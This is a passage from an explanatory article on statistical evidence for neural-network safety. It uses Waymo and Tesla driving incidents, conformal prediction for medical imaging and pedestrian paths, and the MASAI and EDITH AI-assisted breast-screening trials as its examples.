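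Before it lifts the ban, the DMV wants evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo would need about 300 separate closures without an entry to show with 95% confidence that a car enters fewer than 1% of closures. It can gather this evidence without risking a driverless entry, because it is still testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

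### A police officer out of sight

Waymo filed a second recall on 19 November, for a crash on 8 May. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), a post on a car-news site, summarises the filing. Officers were directing traffic by hand at a junction, and the car stopped when one signalled it to. Passing traffic then briefly hid the officer, the junction looked clear, and the car moved forward and hit a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, from Reuters, confirms the outline and reports that Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November.

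An officer's hand signals and a car hidden behind an obstacle are both ordinary, but the crash required them together, along with a gap in the traffic at the wrong moment. A test set could contain thousands of examples of each and still not include the combination.

### Perception, prediction or planning

In most of these cases the public documents don't establish whether the software's perception, prediction or planning failed.

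The first school-bus failures are the exception, because the buses had not changed and the cause was a software fault in a rare situation, not distribution shift. Waymo's cars had long had a planning rule for making way for priority vehicles such as buses. A software release in August 2025 changed how the system predicts the behaviour of other road users. After that, the rule sometimes made a car that had stopped for a school bus drive on, because the system classified the car as blocking the bus. NHTSA is seeking the causes of the incidents after the fix as part of its query.

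According to NHTSA's recall report on the closed-lane incidents in the spring, the software wrongly put avoiding other hazards first "and/or" did not recognise the construction zone. The first would be a planning error and the second a perception error, but the report doesn't state how many cars made each, and its field for describing the cause is blank. In the hand-signal crash, the car understood the officer while the officer was in view, so it probably didn't simply fail to recognise the gesture. The system may have discarded the instruction too soon or misjudged whether the junction was clear.

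In these cases, Waymo's fleet repeatedly made errors in unusual conditions despite a low average crash rate, but the cases don't prove a fault in any one network. This limits how much a generalization bound could have helped Waymo. A bound on how often a network misses a traffic cone would not have covered a case where the car detected the cones but its planner gave more weight to another hazard.

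### Tesla in fog and sun glare

The federal inquiry into Tesla gives more detail about what went wrong. Full Self-Driving is a driver-assistance system that relies on cameras alone and requires a person to supervise it. It includes software that is meant to detect when fog, dust or glare has degraded the cameras' view and warn the driver. In effect, this software has to detect when the car is leaving the conditions in which the system works.

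CarComplaints.com's *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare* traces NHTSA's inquiry into Tesla's FSD system to October 2024, after a Model Y using the system struck and killed a pedestrian. In March 2026 NHTSA raised the inquiry to an engineering analysis, its highest level of investigation, which covers 3,203,754 vehicles. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes the agency's findings on nine incidents. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect poor visibility or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. In each of the additional crashes NHTSA found in Tesla's responses, the system also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla has since updated the warning software, but the update would have affected only three of the nine crashes.

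Nine incidents among 3.2 million vehicles don't give an error rate for fog, which would require the number of miles the system has driven in fog. Tesla also told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling kept it from consistently identifying all such crashes, so the count may be too low.

The analysis was still open in July 2026. On 2 July, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests for information, with answers due by 12 August, according to 凤凰网科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese news item that relays a report from the American site Electrek. One request concerns an internal Tesla document whose title translates as "radar saves us".

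The two companies' designs also differ in who has to act when conditions exceed what the system can handle. Waymo owns its cars and could take all of them off freeways within days. Because Tesla's cars belong to its customers, each driver has to notice the fog and take over, and the car's warning may come too late.

### Borrowing evidence from a similar city

When a self-driving car company starts operating in a new city, it has no driving record there. Insurers must still set a price, so they have to decide how much the company's record in other cities should count. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, proposes weighting the evidence from each city by how much that city resembles the new one.

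The starting point is credibility theory, which actuaries have used for decades. It estimates a city's crash rate as a weighted average of the city's own rate $r_c$ and the overall rate $\bar{r}$:

$$\hat{r}_c = Z_c\, r_c + (1 - Z_c)\,\bar{r}, \qquad Z_c = \frac{E_c}{E_c + K}$$

Here $E_c$ is the number of miles driven in the city. The constant $K$ is larger when rates fluctuate a lot within cities and smaller when cities really differ. Jang applied this to 648 Waymo crashes between June 2025 and April 2026, including minor ones:

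| City | Crashes | Million miles (estimated) | Crashes per million miles | Weight on own rate | Weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 134 | 46.6 | 2.90 | 0.46 | 4.37 |
| San Francisco | 254 | 36.4 | 6.98 | 0.39 | 6.14 |
| Los Angeles | 186 | 25.7 | 7.23 | 0.32 | 6.11 |
| Austin | 74 | 7.3 | 10.15 | 0.12 | 6.12 |

Classical credibility treats all other cities as equally relevant. Jang instead divides each city into hexagons about 460 metres across and describes each one by its roads, junctions, population, land use and past fatal crashes. A small neural network turns each description into a list of 32 numbers and learns to give similar lists to hexagons where human drivers crash at similar rates. Averaging over a city gives its position $\phi(c)$, and the similarity of two cities is

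$$S_{c,c'} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert \phi(c)-\phi(c')\rVert^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

which is 1 for identical cities and approaches 0 for very different ones. The constant $\ell$ sets how fast it falls. The statistical model then assumes that similar cities depart from the average in similar ways. A forecast for Boston borrows mostly from San Francisco (similarity 0.87), and one for Denver from Austin (0.76) and Phoenix (0.74). If a new city resembles none of the others, the forecast has a wider interval.

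The data don't yet support this idea, although it is sensible. Austin and Phoenix have a similarity of 0.91, the highest of any pair among the four cities, but their crash rates differ the most. San Francisco and Los Angeles have a similarity of only 0.54 and almost the same crash rate. The mileage estimates may explain part of the difference between Austin and Phoenix. Jang had to estimate each city's miles from its share of Waymo's total up to December 2025, and Waymo's own figures imply that it drove about 10 million miles in Austin in the first half of 2026 alone. The Austin rate is therefore probably too high, but even half of it would be 75% above the Phoenix rate.

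Jang tested the method by leaving out each city in turn and predicting its crashes from the other three. Assuming one rate for all cities gave much worse predictions than letting cities differ. But the learned similarities did not improve the predictions, and a model that treated the cities as interchangeable scored slightly better. Four cities are too few to tell whether the learned similarities help. In simulations where the similarities were correct by design, the method needed about twelve cities to have an 80% chance of showing an advantage over a simpler measure of distance.

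The forecasts for new cities are correspondingly imprecise. The model's 95% interval runs from 0.2 to 3.9 crashes per million miles for Denver and from 0.05 to 11.3 for Miami. The middle estimates, between 0.7 and 1.2, are also lower than the rate in any city where Waymo has driven, probably because they leave out the effect of the software version that most of the cars use. By the model's estimate, that version multiplies the crash rate by about six. An insurer that based its prices on these middle estimates could lose a lot of money.

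The method assumes that cities with similar maps and similar human crashes will have similar robotaxi crashes. This is weaker than assuming that the cities have the same distribution, and the method transfers only an average. Errors can still differ between cities that look similar on features measured in advance, just as they can between hospitals whose scans look alike. None of the features describes how road crews set out cones or whether police direct traffic by hand, so a city could match Phoenix closely on all of them and still have closures that the cars don't recognise.

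## Guarantees for single predictions: conformal sets and abstention

A bound on the error rate gives the same figure for every patient, whether the scan is clear or barely readable. An insurer can work with a city's average crash rate because it pays for all the crashes together, but a doctor wants to know how far to trust the network's answer for one patient. A car's planning software likewise has to allow for where a particular cyclist may go in the next three seconds.

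Conformal prediction replaces the single answer with a set of answers, such as "melanoma or a harmless mole", and guarantees how often the set contains the true one, a rate called the coverage. The sets tend to be larger when the network is less certain, so a doctor can use their size to judge how uncertain it is about a particular case.

### From calibration cases to a set of answers

The usual version, split conformal prediction, needs a trained network and a calibration set of labelled cases not used in training. Suppose a network assigns a probability to each possible diagnosis of a skin lesion. Its developers have 999 labelled photographs for calibration and want 90% coverage.

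1. They give each photograph a score, which is 1 minus the probability the network assigned to the true diagnosis. A high score means that the truth surprised the network.
2. They sort the 999 scores from smallest to largest.
3. They take the 900th smallest as the threshold, because $(999+1) \times 0.9 = 900$. Say it is 0.85.
4. For a new photograph, they put into the set every diagnosis that would score 0.85 or less, which means every diagnosis with a probability of at least 15%.

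If the network gives a new lesion 50% for melanoma, 35% for a mole and 10% for a keratosis, the set is melanoma and mole. If it gives another lesion 96% for a mole, the set contains only mole.

In general, with $n$ calibration cases and a permitted miss rate $\alpha$, the threshold $\hat q$ is the $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$-th smallest score. The set $C(x)$ contains every answer that scores at most $\hat q$, and

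$$\Pr\left(y_{\text{new}} \in C(x_{\text{new}})\right) \ge 1-\alpha$$

The guarantee follows from ranking the new patient's score with the other 999. If nothing distinguishes the new patient from the rest, that score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places, so it is among the lowest 900 with probability 90%. When it is, the true diagnosis is in the set.

The assumption that nothing distinguishes the new patient is called exchangeability. It means that the 1,000 cases would have been just as likely in any other order. Exchangeability is slightly weaker than the i.i.d. assumption. For example, patients drawn at random from one fixed list, without repeats, are exchangeable but not independent. Exchangeability still fails if the new patient comes from a hospital with a different scanner.

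The guarantee holds even if the network's probabilities are inaccurate, but a poor network needs large sets to include the correct answer 90% of the time. If the only possible answers are "cancer" and "healthy", a large set contains both, so it doesn't help the doctor choose between them.

The 90% is also an average over the calibration sets a developer might have drawn. The earlier bounds kept the error rate separate from $\delta$, the chance of a misleading sample, while conformal prediction combines the two in one probability. With 999 calibration cases this matters little, because the coverage a developer gets is nearly always between 88% and 92%. With 99 cases, about 6% of calibration sets give a coverage below 85%. Silva-Rodríguez and Konukoglu (2026), in *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers*, warn that a user who asks for 90% coverage may get closer to 85% when calibration data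 are scarce.

### One patient and the average patient

The guarantee above applies to marginal coverage, which is the average over all patients. Suppose the sets never contain the true diagnosis for 1% of patients and contain it for 90.9% of the others. Overall coverage is $0.99 \times 90.9\%$, which is 90%, so the guarantee holds, but it is useless to that 1%.

Marginal coverage has the same weakness as accuracy in breast screening, where sets containing only "healthy" would reach 99.4% and miss every cancer.

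A patient wants conditional coverage, a guarantee that holds for people with her own age, history and symptoms. In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) imagine a doctor who gives each patient a range for how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. With 95% marginal coverage, the ranges could be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as they were right often enough for older patients.

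No method can guarantee useful conditional coverage from data alone. Barber and colleagues restate an earlier theorem for measurements that vary continuously. If a method guarantees conditional coverage for practically every patient, whatever the distribution, its ranges must be infinitely wide on average. A new patient's exact combination of measurements has almost certainly never occurred before, so earlier patients provide no information about this one unless we assume that similar patients have similar outcomes.

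Barber and colleagues then tried a weaker requirement, 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of all patients. A crude way to meet it is to use ranges with 99.5% coverage overall. Even if all the misses fell in one such group, they would make up at most 5% of it. But 99.5% ranges can be very wide, and Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do essentially better. The requirement is so strict because it applies to every conceivable group, including those nobody could describe in advance.

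If developers name the groups beforehand, such as makes of scanner, they can calibrate a separate threshold for each one, and the guarantee then holds within each group. They can also group patients by true diagnosis. The Swiss mammography study had 130 cancers. If developers used all of them for calibration, the threshold for including "cancer" would be the 118th smallest of their scores, and at least 90% of new cancers would have "cancer" in their set. For 99%, the threshold would be the largest of the 130 scores. For 99.9%, 130 cancers are too few, and every woman's set would have to include "cancer".

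Group-wise calibration therefore runs into the same shortage of diseased cases as a held-out test. It also can't protect a group that nobody recorded.

### Limiting how much of a tumour is missed

When a network outlines a tumour, "the set contains the true answer" is too strict, since no outline is exactly right. Conformal risk control limits the average of a chosen loss instead, such as the share of the tumour that lies outside the outline. The network gives each point in the scan a probability of being tumour, and the outline includes every point above a cut-off $\lambda$. Lowering $\lambda$ can only reduce the share missed. If $L_i(\lambda)$ is that share in calibration scan $i$, developers choose the highest cut-off for which

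$$\frac{1}{n+1}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} L_i(\lambda) + 1\right) \le \alpha$$

The added 1 accounts for the worst case, in which the next patient's tumour is missed completely. If the scans are exchangeable, the expected share of that tumour missed is then at most $\alpha$. With 99 calibration scans and a limit of $\alpha = 10\%$, the average share missed in calibration must be at most 9.1%. With fewer than nine calibration scans, the limit can be met only by marking the whole image.

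Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Lesion Segmentation for 3D Medical Images*, used a related method on CT scans of kidney tumours. With the usual cut-off of 0.5, five networks missed between 49% and 58% of the tumour on average. Tan and colleagues then chose cut-offs meant to keep the share missed to 10% or less in at least 80% of new scans, and the average share missed fell to between 4.7% and 6.5%. The guarantee still allows up to one scan in five to exceed the 10% limit by any amount.

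A limit on the average leaves even more room for bad cases. *Bound-Aware Per-Organ Recall Risk Control for Multi-Organ CT Segmentation* (Adhikary, Chabi and Mastmeyer, 2026) compared the two kinds of guarantee on outlines of abdominal organs, using 25 calibration scans and a 10% limit. Conformal risk control kept the average below the limit, but for the worst organ 17.4% of scans exceeded it, and in some scans the outline missed nearly the whole organ. A stricter rule, which keeps the average below the limit with high probability over the draw of calibration scans, reduced that share from 17.4% to 1.0%.

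Lower cut-offs also mark more healthy tissue, which someone then has to check. A better network reduces this extra work. *Conformal Risk Training* (2025) took the risk limit into account while training a network to outline polyps in colonoscopy images. This network marked 23% to 42% less healthy tissue, on average, than networks that had the limit applied only after training.

The guarantee covers only the loss that developers chose. A limit on missed tumour volume hardly restricts the number of small tumours missed. *Lesion Overlap Ranks PET Segmentation Models* (2026) reports on a network that missed 55% of lesions smaller than 15 mm, but in the median patient, the lesions it missed entirely made up only 0.3% of the tumour volume. A limit on volume would give little protection to a patient whose one new metastasis is small.

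Paul, Shovo and Lee (2026) found a similar problem and addressed it with group-wise calibration in *Region-aware error triage for medical image segmentation with groupwise conformal risk control*. They left the network's outlines unchanged and trained a second network to highlight possible errors for a reviewer to check. The highlighting was allowed to miss 20% of the wrong pixels on average. Most wrong pixels lie close to the outline, where a reviewer would look anyway, but the more serious errors, such as an overlooked part of a lesion, tend to be further away.

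| | Skin photographs | Breast ultrasound |
|---|---|---|
| All errors missed, one threshold | 18.1% | 17.9% |
| Distant errors missed, one threshold | 31.8% | 36.4% |
| Distant errors missed, separate thresholds | 19.3% | 20.9% |
| Image to review, one threshold | 9.8% | 15.1% |
| Image to review, separate thresholds | 11.4% | 20.0% |

A single threshold met the overall target but missed about a third of the distant errors. Separate thresholds for near and distant errors corrected this, but reviewers would have to look at somewhat more of each image. The ultrasound figure of 20.9% is slightly above the target, which can happen on any one test set because the guarantee holds only on average. The ultrasound collection also doesn't identify patients, so some images may come from the same woman, and the exchangeability assumption may not hold.

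### Regions around other road users

In a self-driving car, a network predicts a pedestrian's position at each moment over the next few seconds. Conformal prediction surrounds each predicted position with a region that the planner must keep out of.

Suppose developers have recordings of 999 encounters with pedestrians, and the network predicts 30 positions over three seconds. Each encounter's score is the largest distance between a predicted position and the real one at that moment. For 95% coverage, the threshold is the 950th smallest score, say 1.2 metres. In at least 95% of new encounters, the pedestrian stays within 1.2 metres of the predicted position at all 30 moments. A car that stays outside the 1.2-metre circles around the predicted positions will not hit the pedestrian in those encounters. *Who Moved My Distribution* (2025) uses a similar score, the largest error over all moments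 and all other road users.

A single radius for the whole path is larger than necessary at early moments, because predictions are usually better for the next half second than for three seconds ahead. *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (2026) calibrates each moment separately, so the regions around vehicles on a highway can grow with time. But 95% coverage at each moment does not guarantee 95% coverage of the whole path. Developers could guarantee that by adding up the miss rates, but they would need 99.83% coverage at each of the 30 moments, and at least 599 recorded encounters instead of 19. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) calls this addition naive and gets tighter regions by weighting the errors at different moments before taking the largest.

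At 95% confidence, the pedestrian may still end up outside the radius in one encounter in twenty. Most of these misses will not end in a collision, since the pedestrian may step away from the car or the car may brake. Lowering the miss rate to one in a million, the target in the earlier braking example, would require at least 999,999 recorded encounters, and with that many, the radius would be the largest error among them. A car that kept that far from everyone might be unable to cross a busy junction. *Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction* (2025) lets the planner balance the confidence level against travel time.

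Exchangeability is also harder to justify on the road than in a clinic, because the car's behaviour affects how pedestrians move. If developers calibrate on recordings of a cautious car and then let it drive more boldly, pedestrians will react differently and the old threshold may be too small. *Who Moved My Distribution* recalibrates in rounds, using recordings of the paths pedestrians take in response to the latest version of the planner.

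Other methods adjust the threshold during the drive, widening the regions after a miss and narrowing them when predictions are good. *CoCoNav* (2026) applies this idea to robots that move through crowds. Its guarantee limits the share of misses over a long run, so misses may still cluster when conditions change, such as at the start of a snowfall. Cars have an advantage over clinics here because their sensors usually show where the pedestrian went a second or two later, so no expert has to supply the answer. This doesn't help with a pedestrian the car never detected, because there is no predicted path to correct.

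### Handing over the hard cases

A network can also abstain and leave uncertain cases to a person. With conformal sets, the obvious rule is to accept the network's answer when the set contains only one answer, and otherwise to refer the patient to a doctor. The breast-screening trials in the next section similarly use a score to decide how many radiologists read each examination.

Under this rule, the network's error rate on the patients it handles alone can be higher than the guarantee seems to allow. Suppose 1,000 patients are tested for one disease with 90% coverage, and 400 of them get a set with both answers. Those 400 sets can't be wrong, so all 100 misses fall among the 600 patients who got a single answer. The network is wrong for one in six of the patients it handles alone, even though its coverage is 90%.

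Developers who want a limit on the errors in the accepted cases should calculate it from those cases. The binomial bound works if they fix the rule for abstaining before they look at the test results. Suppose the pedestrian network from earlier sections, with 60 errors in 2,000 held-out images, could refer its least certain images to a person:

| Images referred | Errors among the rest | Measured error | 95% upper limit |
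|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 of 2,000 | 3.0% | 3.7% |
| 10% | 20 of 1,800 | 1.1% | 1.6% |
| 30% | 5 of 1,400 | 0.4% | 0.8% |

The counts are invented, but it is common for the first referrals to remove many errors and for later ones to remove fewer per image referred. Paul and colleagues measured a similar trade-off. When they lowered the permitted share of missed errors from 20% to 10%, the part of the image that a reviewer had to check rose from 11.4% to 18.9% for skin photographs and from 20.0% to 30.9% for ultrasound.

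Referring more uncertain cases to a human still misses some errors, because the network makes them with high confidence. In one of Paul and colleagues' ultrasound images, the first network missed a small lesion entirely, and the second estimated little uncertainty there. No uncertainty threshold would have highlighted the whole lesion without also highlighting much of the image.

People who handle referred cases also make mistakes, as Waymo's remote assistant did with the school bus in Austin, and these cases are often hard for anyone. Referrals can also arrive all at once, as they did during the San Francisco power failure. A hospital can leave a scan until the next morning, but a car has to act within about a second. It can slow down or stop, which is sensible on a quiet street but dangerous in the fast lane of a freeway.

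### A fall from 90% to under 25%

*Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (Eniolade, 2026) reports an extreme example of coverage falling when exchangeability fails. Eniolade trained five chronic kidney disease models on the records of patients at a hospital in Vellore, India, and calibrated them for 90% coverage on 60 of that hospital's patients. Coverage ranged from 80% to 98% on other patients from the same hospital, but from 21% to 25% on 97 patients from a hospital in Boston.

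The models used clinical records such as blood tests, not images, and none of them was a neural network. The test was also unusually harsh. In the Indian data 62.5% of patients had the disease, compared with 23.7% in Boston. The Boston records lacked 7 of the 24 measurements the models used, and Eniolade filled the gaps with typical values from the Indian data. The models then ranked the Boston patients about as well as guessing would. Eniolade calls this a stress test, not an estimate of performance in any real clinic, so a hospital shouldn't expect its own coverage to fall this far.

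The study is more informative about what a doctor would have noticed. One model, a logistic regression, gave a set containing a single answer for each of the 97 patients. It was right for 23 of them, exactly the number who had the disease, so it probably classified everyone as ill. Nothing in its sets would have alerted a doctor to the errors. Another model, built from decision trees, gave an empty set for 51 patients, meaning that neither answer fitted the calibration data. At the Indian hospital it had done this for only 2 of 61 patients. A clinic could have noticed that increase without knowing any of the diagnoses.

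Eniolade argues that the collapse is useful because an operator who sees coverage fall from 97% to 22% learns at once that the model is being used on patients it doesn't suit. This is a fair reason to think conformal prediction has some value under distribution shift, since a stated target of 90% gives the operator something definite to check. However, an ordinary error rate with a stated limit would allow the same check.

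The operator needs the true diagnoses of new patients to detect a fall in coverage. Ten are enough for a fall this large. If the operator raises an alarm when five or fewer of ten sets contain the true diagnosis, a model with 22% coverage triggers it 99% of the time, while a model that still has 90% coverage triggers it about once in 600 checks. Detecting a fall from 90% to 80% takes about 80 diagnoses. If that fall affects only women with cancer, the clinic needs about 80 women with cancer and must screen some 13,000 women to find them.

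Alarms that only compare new data with old predict coverage poorly. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (Lee, 2026) studied eight prediction tasks on business supply-chain data from before and during the COVID-19 pandemic. Standard detectors reported a shift in all eight. Coverage fell by 77.1 percentage points in one task and by 0.1 in another, and the detectors' readings gave almost no indication of which tasks would lose much coverage.

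A hospital can recalibrate once it has labelled cases of its own. Adhikary and colleagues took cut-offs calibrated on one collection of CT scans and applied them to another, where the average share of the organ missed exceeded the 10% limit for 7 of 12 organs. For the duodenum, it rose from 6% to 30%. For the six easiest organs, 10 to 15 local scans were enough to restore the average guarantee, and 25 to 40 restored the stricter one. For some others, such as the gallbladder, even 100 scans didn't give a useful cut-off, because the network could meet the limit only by also marking a lot of other tissue.

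Recalibration restores the coverage, but it can't improve the model's ability to distinguish sick patients from healthy ones. In Boston, giving every patient a set containing only "healthy" would already be right for 76% of them. To reach 90% coverage, a model that ranks patients no better than chance would have to give both answers for more than half of them.

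## Clinical trials as evidence about the whole system

Prediction sets with the right coverage help patients only if doctors make better decisions with them. A doctor may ignore a correct warning, or accept a wrong answer she would have rejected on her own. Bounds on a network's error rate don't account for these mistakes because they apply only to the network. A randomized trial measures the combined effect of software, doctors and clinic on patients, much as a crash rate measures the safety of a car with all its backup systems.

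The network's performance and the patients' outcomes can differ widely. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial in which some doctors had access to the language model GPT-4 while working through written cases and others did not. The doctors with access scored 76% and the others 74%, which was not a significant difference, yet GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

Tests on old mammograms have the same limitation. In the Norwegian study, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, version 1.7 of Transpara gave its top score of 10 to 45.0% of the interval cancers, all in women whom radiologists had cleared. But it gives a 10 to about a tenth of all women, and no programme would recall them all. The number of cancers caught therefore depends on which suspicious spots radiologists take seriously, which can't be learned from old images. *Artificial Intelligence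 as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses another Norwegian estimate, that triage could remove about 70% of human readings and miss only 2.7% of screen-detected cancers. This estimate also comes from past examinations, so it can't include any change in how radiologists read once they know the score.

In a trial, patients are randomly assigned to get the software or not. The groups therefore differ in age, tissue and everything else only by chance, and the confidence interval accounts for those differences. The trial's control group also provides the human benchmark, which Waymo has to build from police records and then correct.

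### How the Swedish trial worked

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the methods of MASAI, a trial that randomized 105,934 women at four sites in southwest Sweden between April 2021 and December 2022. In the standard group, two radiologists read each examination. In the other group, Transpara 1.7 scored each examination first, then one radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9 and two read those with a 10. Radiologists could see the score from the start, but they turned on the marks around suspicious areas only after finishing their own reading. Their instructions were to recall the women with the highest 1% of scores unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

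The software failed to analyse 342 examinations. Those examinations had standard readings, but the trial still counted the women in the AI group. This rule, called intention to treat, keeps the groups as they were randomly assigned. It also means that the results include software failures, which a test of the classifier would usually leave out.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, report the main outcome, the rate of interval cancers. The table combines the two papers, with 95% intervals for the ratios:

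| | AI-supported | Standard | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 | |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 | 0.88 (0.65–1.18) |
| Cancers found at screening per 1,000 | 6.4 | 5.0 | 1.29 (1.09–1.51) |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 | 1.08 (0.99–1.17) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% | |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% | |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 | |

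Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44% in both the interim analysis and the whole trial. The AI group had 83 more recalls than the standard group and 76 more cancers found at screening, so the two groups had nearly the same number of false alarms.

### A margin chosen in advance

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial. Such a trial asks whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a stated margin. This suits a method whose main attraction is that it saves labour, since a health service may accept it without proof that it finds more cancers. MASAI's margin was 20%. If $r$ is the rate of interval cancers, the trial had to show that

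$$\frac{r_{\text{AI}}}{r_{\text{standard}}} < 1.20$$

and it would succeed if the whole 95% confidence interval lay below 1.20. The upper end was 1.18. Only 2.5% of the permitted error lies on that side, so the result has the form of a guarantee with $\delta = 0.025$. The interval relies on an approximation, but a good one at these numbers. The guarantee limits how much worse AI-supported screening is than standard screening, and not how often either of them fails.

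The researchers had to fix the margin before they saw the data, because afterwards they could always have chosen one that the result met. Choosing the margin is a value judgement. At the Swedish rate, a 20% margin allows up to 0.35 extra interval cancers per 1,000 women.

The 12% reduction in interval cancers in the AI group is an estimate, and the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in about 41% of such trials. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026), a position paper by an expert panel, therefore calls the reduction nonsignificant. The trial did establish that AI-supported screening was not worse by more than the margin. A trial would need about 1.2 million women to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 12% reduction.

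MASAI's confidence interval is wide at the scale of a national health service. NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial* puts the NHS programme at around 2.1 million screenings a year. At Swedish rates, the confidence interval is consistent with anything from about 1,300 fewer interval cancers a year to about 670 more.

The trial also passed narrowly. The rates correspond to 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the standard group. With so few cancers, the AI group needed about 11% fewer than the standard group to show that it was not 20% worse. Two more in the AI group would have put the upper limit at 1.21, above the margin of 1.20. If the two methods had the same true rate of interval cancers, a trial of this size would have met the margin only about a quarter of the time.

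### Seventy-six more found, eleven fewer missed

The evidence that AI-supported screening detects more cancers is stronger, since the confidence interval for that ratio is entirely above 1. But the AI group had 76 more cancers detected at screening and only 11 fewer interval cancers. Chance may explain part of this gap of 65. The rest must be cancers that standard reading would have found at a later screening, or that would never have caused symptoms. Finding the first kind early may save lives, while finding the second kind, known as overdiagnosis, leads to needless treatment.

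This makes the rise in sensitivity hard to interpret, because the trial counts only cancers diagnosed by the end of follow-up. If all 65 were harmless, leaving them out would lower the AI group's sensitivity from 80.5% to 76.9%. If instead the standard group had 65 similar cancers still undiagnosed, its true sensitivity was about 62% and the benefit of AI was larger than reported.

The types of cancer found suggest that many of the extra cancers detected in the AI group were clinically important. Hernström and colleagues counted 270 invasive cancers in the AI group and 217 in the standard group, and most of the additional ones were small and had not reached the lymph nodes. The AI group also had 23 more in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue, but none of the increase was in the lowest grade. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis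 or deaths from breast cancer.

### One region, one network, one machine

The trial's guarantee covers women like those at the four sites, screened with the same equipment and readers. Every mammogram came from one model of GE machine, and the Swiss study suggests that a commercial network's sensitivity can depend heavily on the machine's make. With a different machine, more cancers might score below 10 and so be checked by only one reader.

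Sixteen radiologists did all the reading. Eleven read more than 5,000 examinations a year, and all but two had over five years' experience, so they may catch more of the software's mistakes than less practised readers would. They also knew which group each examination belonged to, so some may have read more carefully when working without a colleague. In countries where one radiologist already reads each mammogram, the software wouldn't save this labour, and the comparison with two readers doesn't show what it would add.

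The European panel lists two non-randomized studies in which detection also rose, by 17% and 18%, though neither figure covers interval cancers. Differences between the women screened with and without AI could explain these increases, but the studies make it less likely that the gain in southwest Sweden was specific to that region.

### Four AI systems at thirty sites

NHS England announced in November 2026 that a much larger trial, EDITH, had begun recruiting in Cambridge. Nearly 700,000 women are to take part over three years at 30 sites. The University of Warwick's *EDITH Participant Information Sheet* (2026) lists centres in all four nations of the United Kingdom.

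The trial's registration, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), describes three groups. In the first, two people read each examination, as is standard. In the second, the software replaces the second reader and looks for cancers that the first reader may have missed. In the third, which resembles MASAI, one person reads the examinations that the software rates low risk and two people read those it rates high risk. The trial randomly assigns whole clinic days, rather than individual women, to the three groups.

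Each centre uses one AI system, also assigned at random. The trial will include four systems, so it can show whether the benefit depends on one company's product. With thirty centres, each system will be used at only seven or eight, too few for a precise comparison. The researchers therefore plan to run the systems on the same stored mammograms and compare their results by make of machine, age, ethnicity and breast density. This comparison will test the networks without the readers.

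EDITH also sets a margin of 2 extra recalls per 1,000 women. MASAI would not have met it, because its AI group had 1.5 more recalls per 1,000, with a 95% interval from 0.2 fewer to 3.2 more, and the upper limit exceeds the margin. Even with 220,000 women in each group, the same recall rates would give an upper limit of about 2.3. Each cancer found at screening requires a recall, so a system can miss this margin by finding more cancer. The recall result can therefore only be interpreted alongside the detection rate.

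Interval cancers are a secondary outcome in EDITH. British women attend screening every three years, and recruitment is due to end in November 2028, so full results on interval cancers are unlikely before late 2031. They should be more precise than MASAI's. If interval cancers occur at the Swedish rate, and ignoring the grouping by clinic day, the confidence interval for the ratio would extend about 15% either side of the estimate, compared with about 35% in MASAI. The researchers will also count cancers found at the next screening. There should be fewer of these in the AI groups if AI mostly finds cancers earlier, but the drop will be smaller if many of the extra cancers are overdiagnosed.

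### The reader as a safeguard

NHS England's clinical director for cancer promises that in EDITH "every scan will still be seen by a specialist". How much this protects women depends on the factor $q$ from the earlier braking example, which here is the share of the software's mistakes that the specialist misses. The specialist is a fully independent check only if the software's answer has no effect on her judgement.

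*Augmentation or erosion?* reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists classified mammograms after seeing a suggestion they believed came from AI. Very experienced radiologists were right 82.3% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong, so their error rate tripled from about 18% to 55%. An analyst who multiplied the software's error rate by 18% would underestimate how often the software and the radiologist are both wrong by a factor of about three.

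Newer studies show similar but smaller effects. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), people reading X-rays became 13.4 percentage points more accurate when the AI was right and 4.8 points less accurate when it was wrong. On these figures, AI improves average accuracy if it is right more than about 26% of the time. For students, who lost 9.6 points when the AI was wrong, the threshold is 42%. Almost any usable network would exceed these thresholds, so average accuracy can improve even when readers become worse at catching the network's errors.

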